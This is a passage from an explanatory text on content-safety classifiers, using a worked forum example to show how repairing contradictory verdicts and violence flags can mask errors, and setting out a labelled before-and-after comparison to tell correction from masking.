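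Settling disagreements by majority vote carries a similar risk. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), two general models acting as judges agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80) but much less with Llama Guard (0.24 and 0.28). In a vote among the three, the two general models would usually outvote Llama Guard, whether or not it was right.

Suppose a forum's classifier screens 100,000 messages and gives each one an overall verdict and a violence flag. For 100 messages, the verdict is "safe" but the violence flag is on. The forum's policy treats all violent content as unsafe, and we can assume these 100 messages contain no other kind of harm, so exactly one of the two outputs is wrong for each of them. Suppose 35 of them are violent and 65 are harmless.

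The forum acts on the overall verdict. It could change all 100 verdicts to "unsafe", or keep the output with the more confident score and change the other to match. Assume that the more confident output is right for 75 of the 100 messages, and that human reviewers are right 95 percent of the time.

| | Violent messages passed | Harmless messages blocked | Messages a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
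| No repair | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "unsafe" | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| More confident output | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Human review | about 2 | about 3 | 100 |

Following the more confident output lowers the number of wrong decisions from 35 to 25. It also halves the number of wrong outputs, from 100 to 50. Before the repair, each of the 100 messages had one right output and one wrong one. Afterwards, 75 messages have no wrong outputs and 25 have two, because the repair replaced their only correct output with a wrong one.

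More generally, if a repair chooses correctly for a share r of N such contradictions, the number of wrong outputs goes from N to

$$2(1-r)N$$

A repair that chose at random would leave this number unchanged on average, but all the contradictions would be gone.

The remaining errors are also much harder to find. Before the repair, anyone who read the 100 contradictory messages would have seen all the errors among them. After it, the 25 wrong decisions are scattered among 100,000 messages with coherent outputs. A random audit of 1,000 messages would have a 78 percent chance of missing all of them.

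### Repairing the output and keeping the warning

Repairing the outputs can still be justified, because the forum has to show or block a message immediately, often before anyone could read it, and 25 wrong decisions are better than 35. A large service might also have far more contradictions than its staff could review. If it left the outputs unrepaired, it would make worse decisions to keep warnings that nobody follows up.

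The forum can both act on the repaired output and store the original scores with a note of the constraint they broke. Staff can then review as many contradictions as they have time for. If they read a random 20 of the 100, they would find about five wrong decisions. That would be enough to show that the repair often fails, though not to estimate its error rate precisely.

The repaired scores can't replace the originals, because different contradictions can end up with the same ones. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 are a serious contradiction and scores of 0.6 and 0.5 are a slight one, but both pairs become 0.55 and 0.55 when the program moves them to the nearest coherent point.

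Storing the original scores works best when the repair is a separate step after training. When the repair is the network's last layer, as in Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's design, contradictions in the scores before that layer don't help find errors. A model trained to give paraphrases the same score has no unrepaired scores to store. Its developers could keep the previous version, run both on a sample of traffic, and label the items on which only the old version contradicts itself.

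### Separating correction from masking

Measuring consistency before and after a repair can't separate correction from masking, because both remove the contradiction. The developer has to compare the outputs with correct labels:

1. Run the classifier on a sample of items and save the outputs from before and after the change. The sample should include items with and without contradictions.
2. Have people label the items without seeing either set of outputs.
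3. Count the verdicts that went from wrong to right, and those that went from right to wrong.
4. Count the items that were contradictory before and are now coherent but wrong. These are the masked errors.

In the forum example, following the more confident output changes 40 verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe". Of these changes, 25 are corrections and 15 are new errors, a net gain of 10 correct verdicts. The repair leaves 25 masked errors: the 15 harmless messages that the forum now blocks, and 10 violent messages that it still passes but that have lost their violence flag.

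A hundred items may be too few to show that the repair helps. If the repair were as likely to correct a verdict as to spoil one, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15 percent of the time. With 400 items and the same proportions, the split would be 100 to 60, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time.

Labelling only the changed verdicts takes less work and still gives the net gain, because the unchanged verdicts cancel out. However, it would miss the 10 violent messages whose verdict stayed "safe". A developer who retrains the model also needs labels for items that were coherent from the start, because training can change those verdicts too.

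The comparison should also include a control. A repair that flags more messages will usually catch more harmful ones, even if the constraint contributes nothing. The forum could lower its ordinary threshold until it blocks 40 more messages and count how many of them are violent. If the lower threshold also catches 25 or more, the forum could get the same benefit without the repair.

Published results rarely show how many verdicts became right and how many became wrong. In Pinneri and Louizos's work, averaging pushed the guard models' scores towards safe, but the accuracy figures showed only the net effect. Ding gives more detail about a different change, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step. On the same questions, the majority answer changed from wrong to right two to five times as often as from right to wrong.

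Labeling errors can bias the comparison. If most of the errors are harmless prompts labeled harmful, as in the benchmarks used for *HaloGuard 1.0*, a repair that blocks more harmless prompts would get credit for catching harm. Reviewers should therefore relabel at least the items whose judgments changed, using the policy the classifier is meant to apply.
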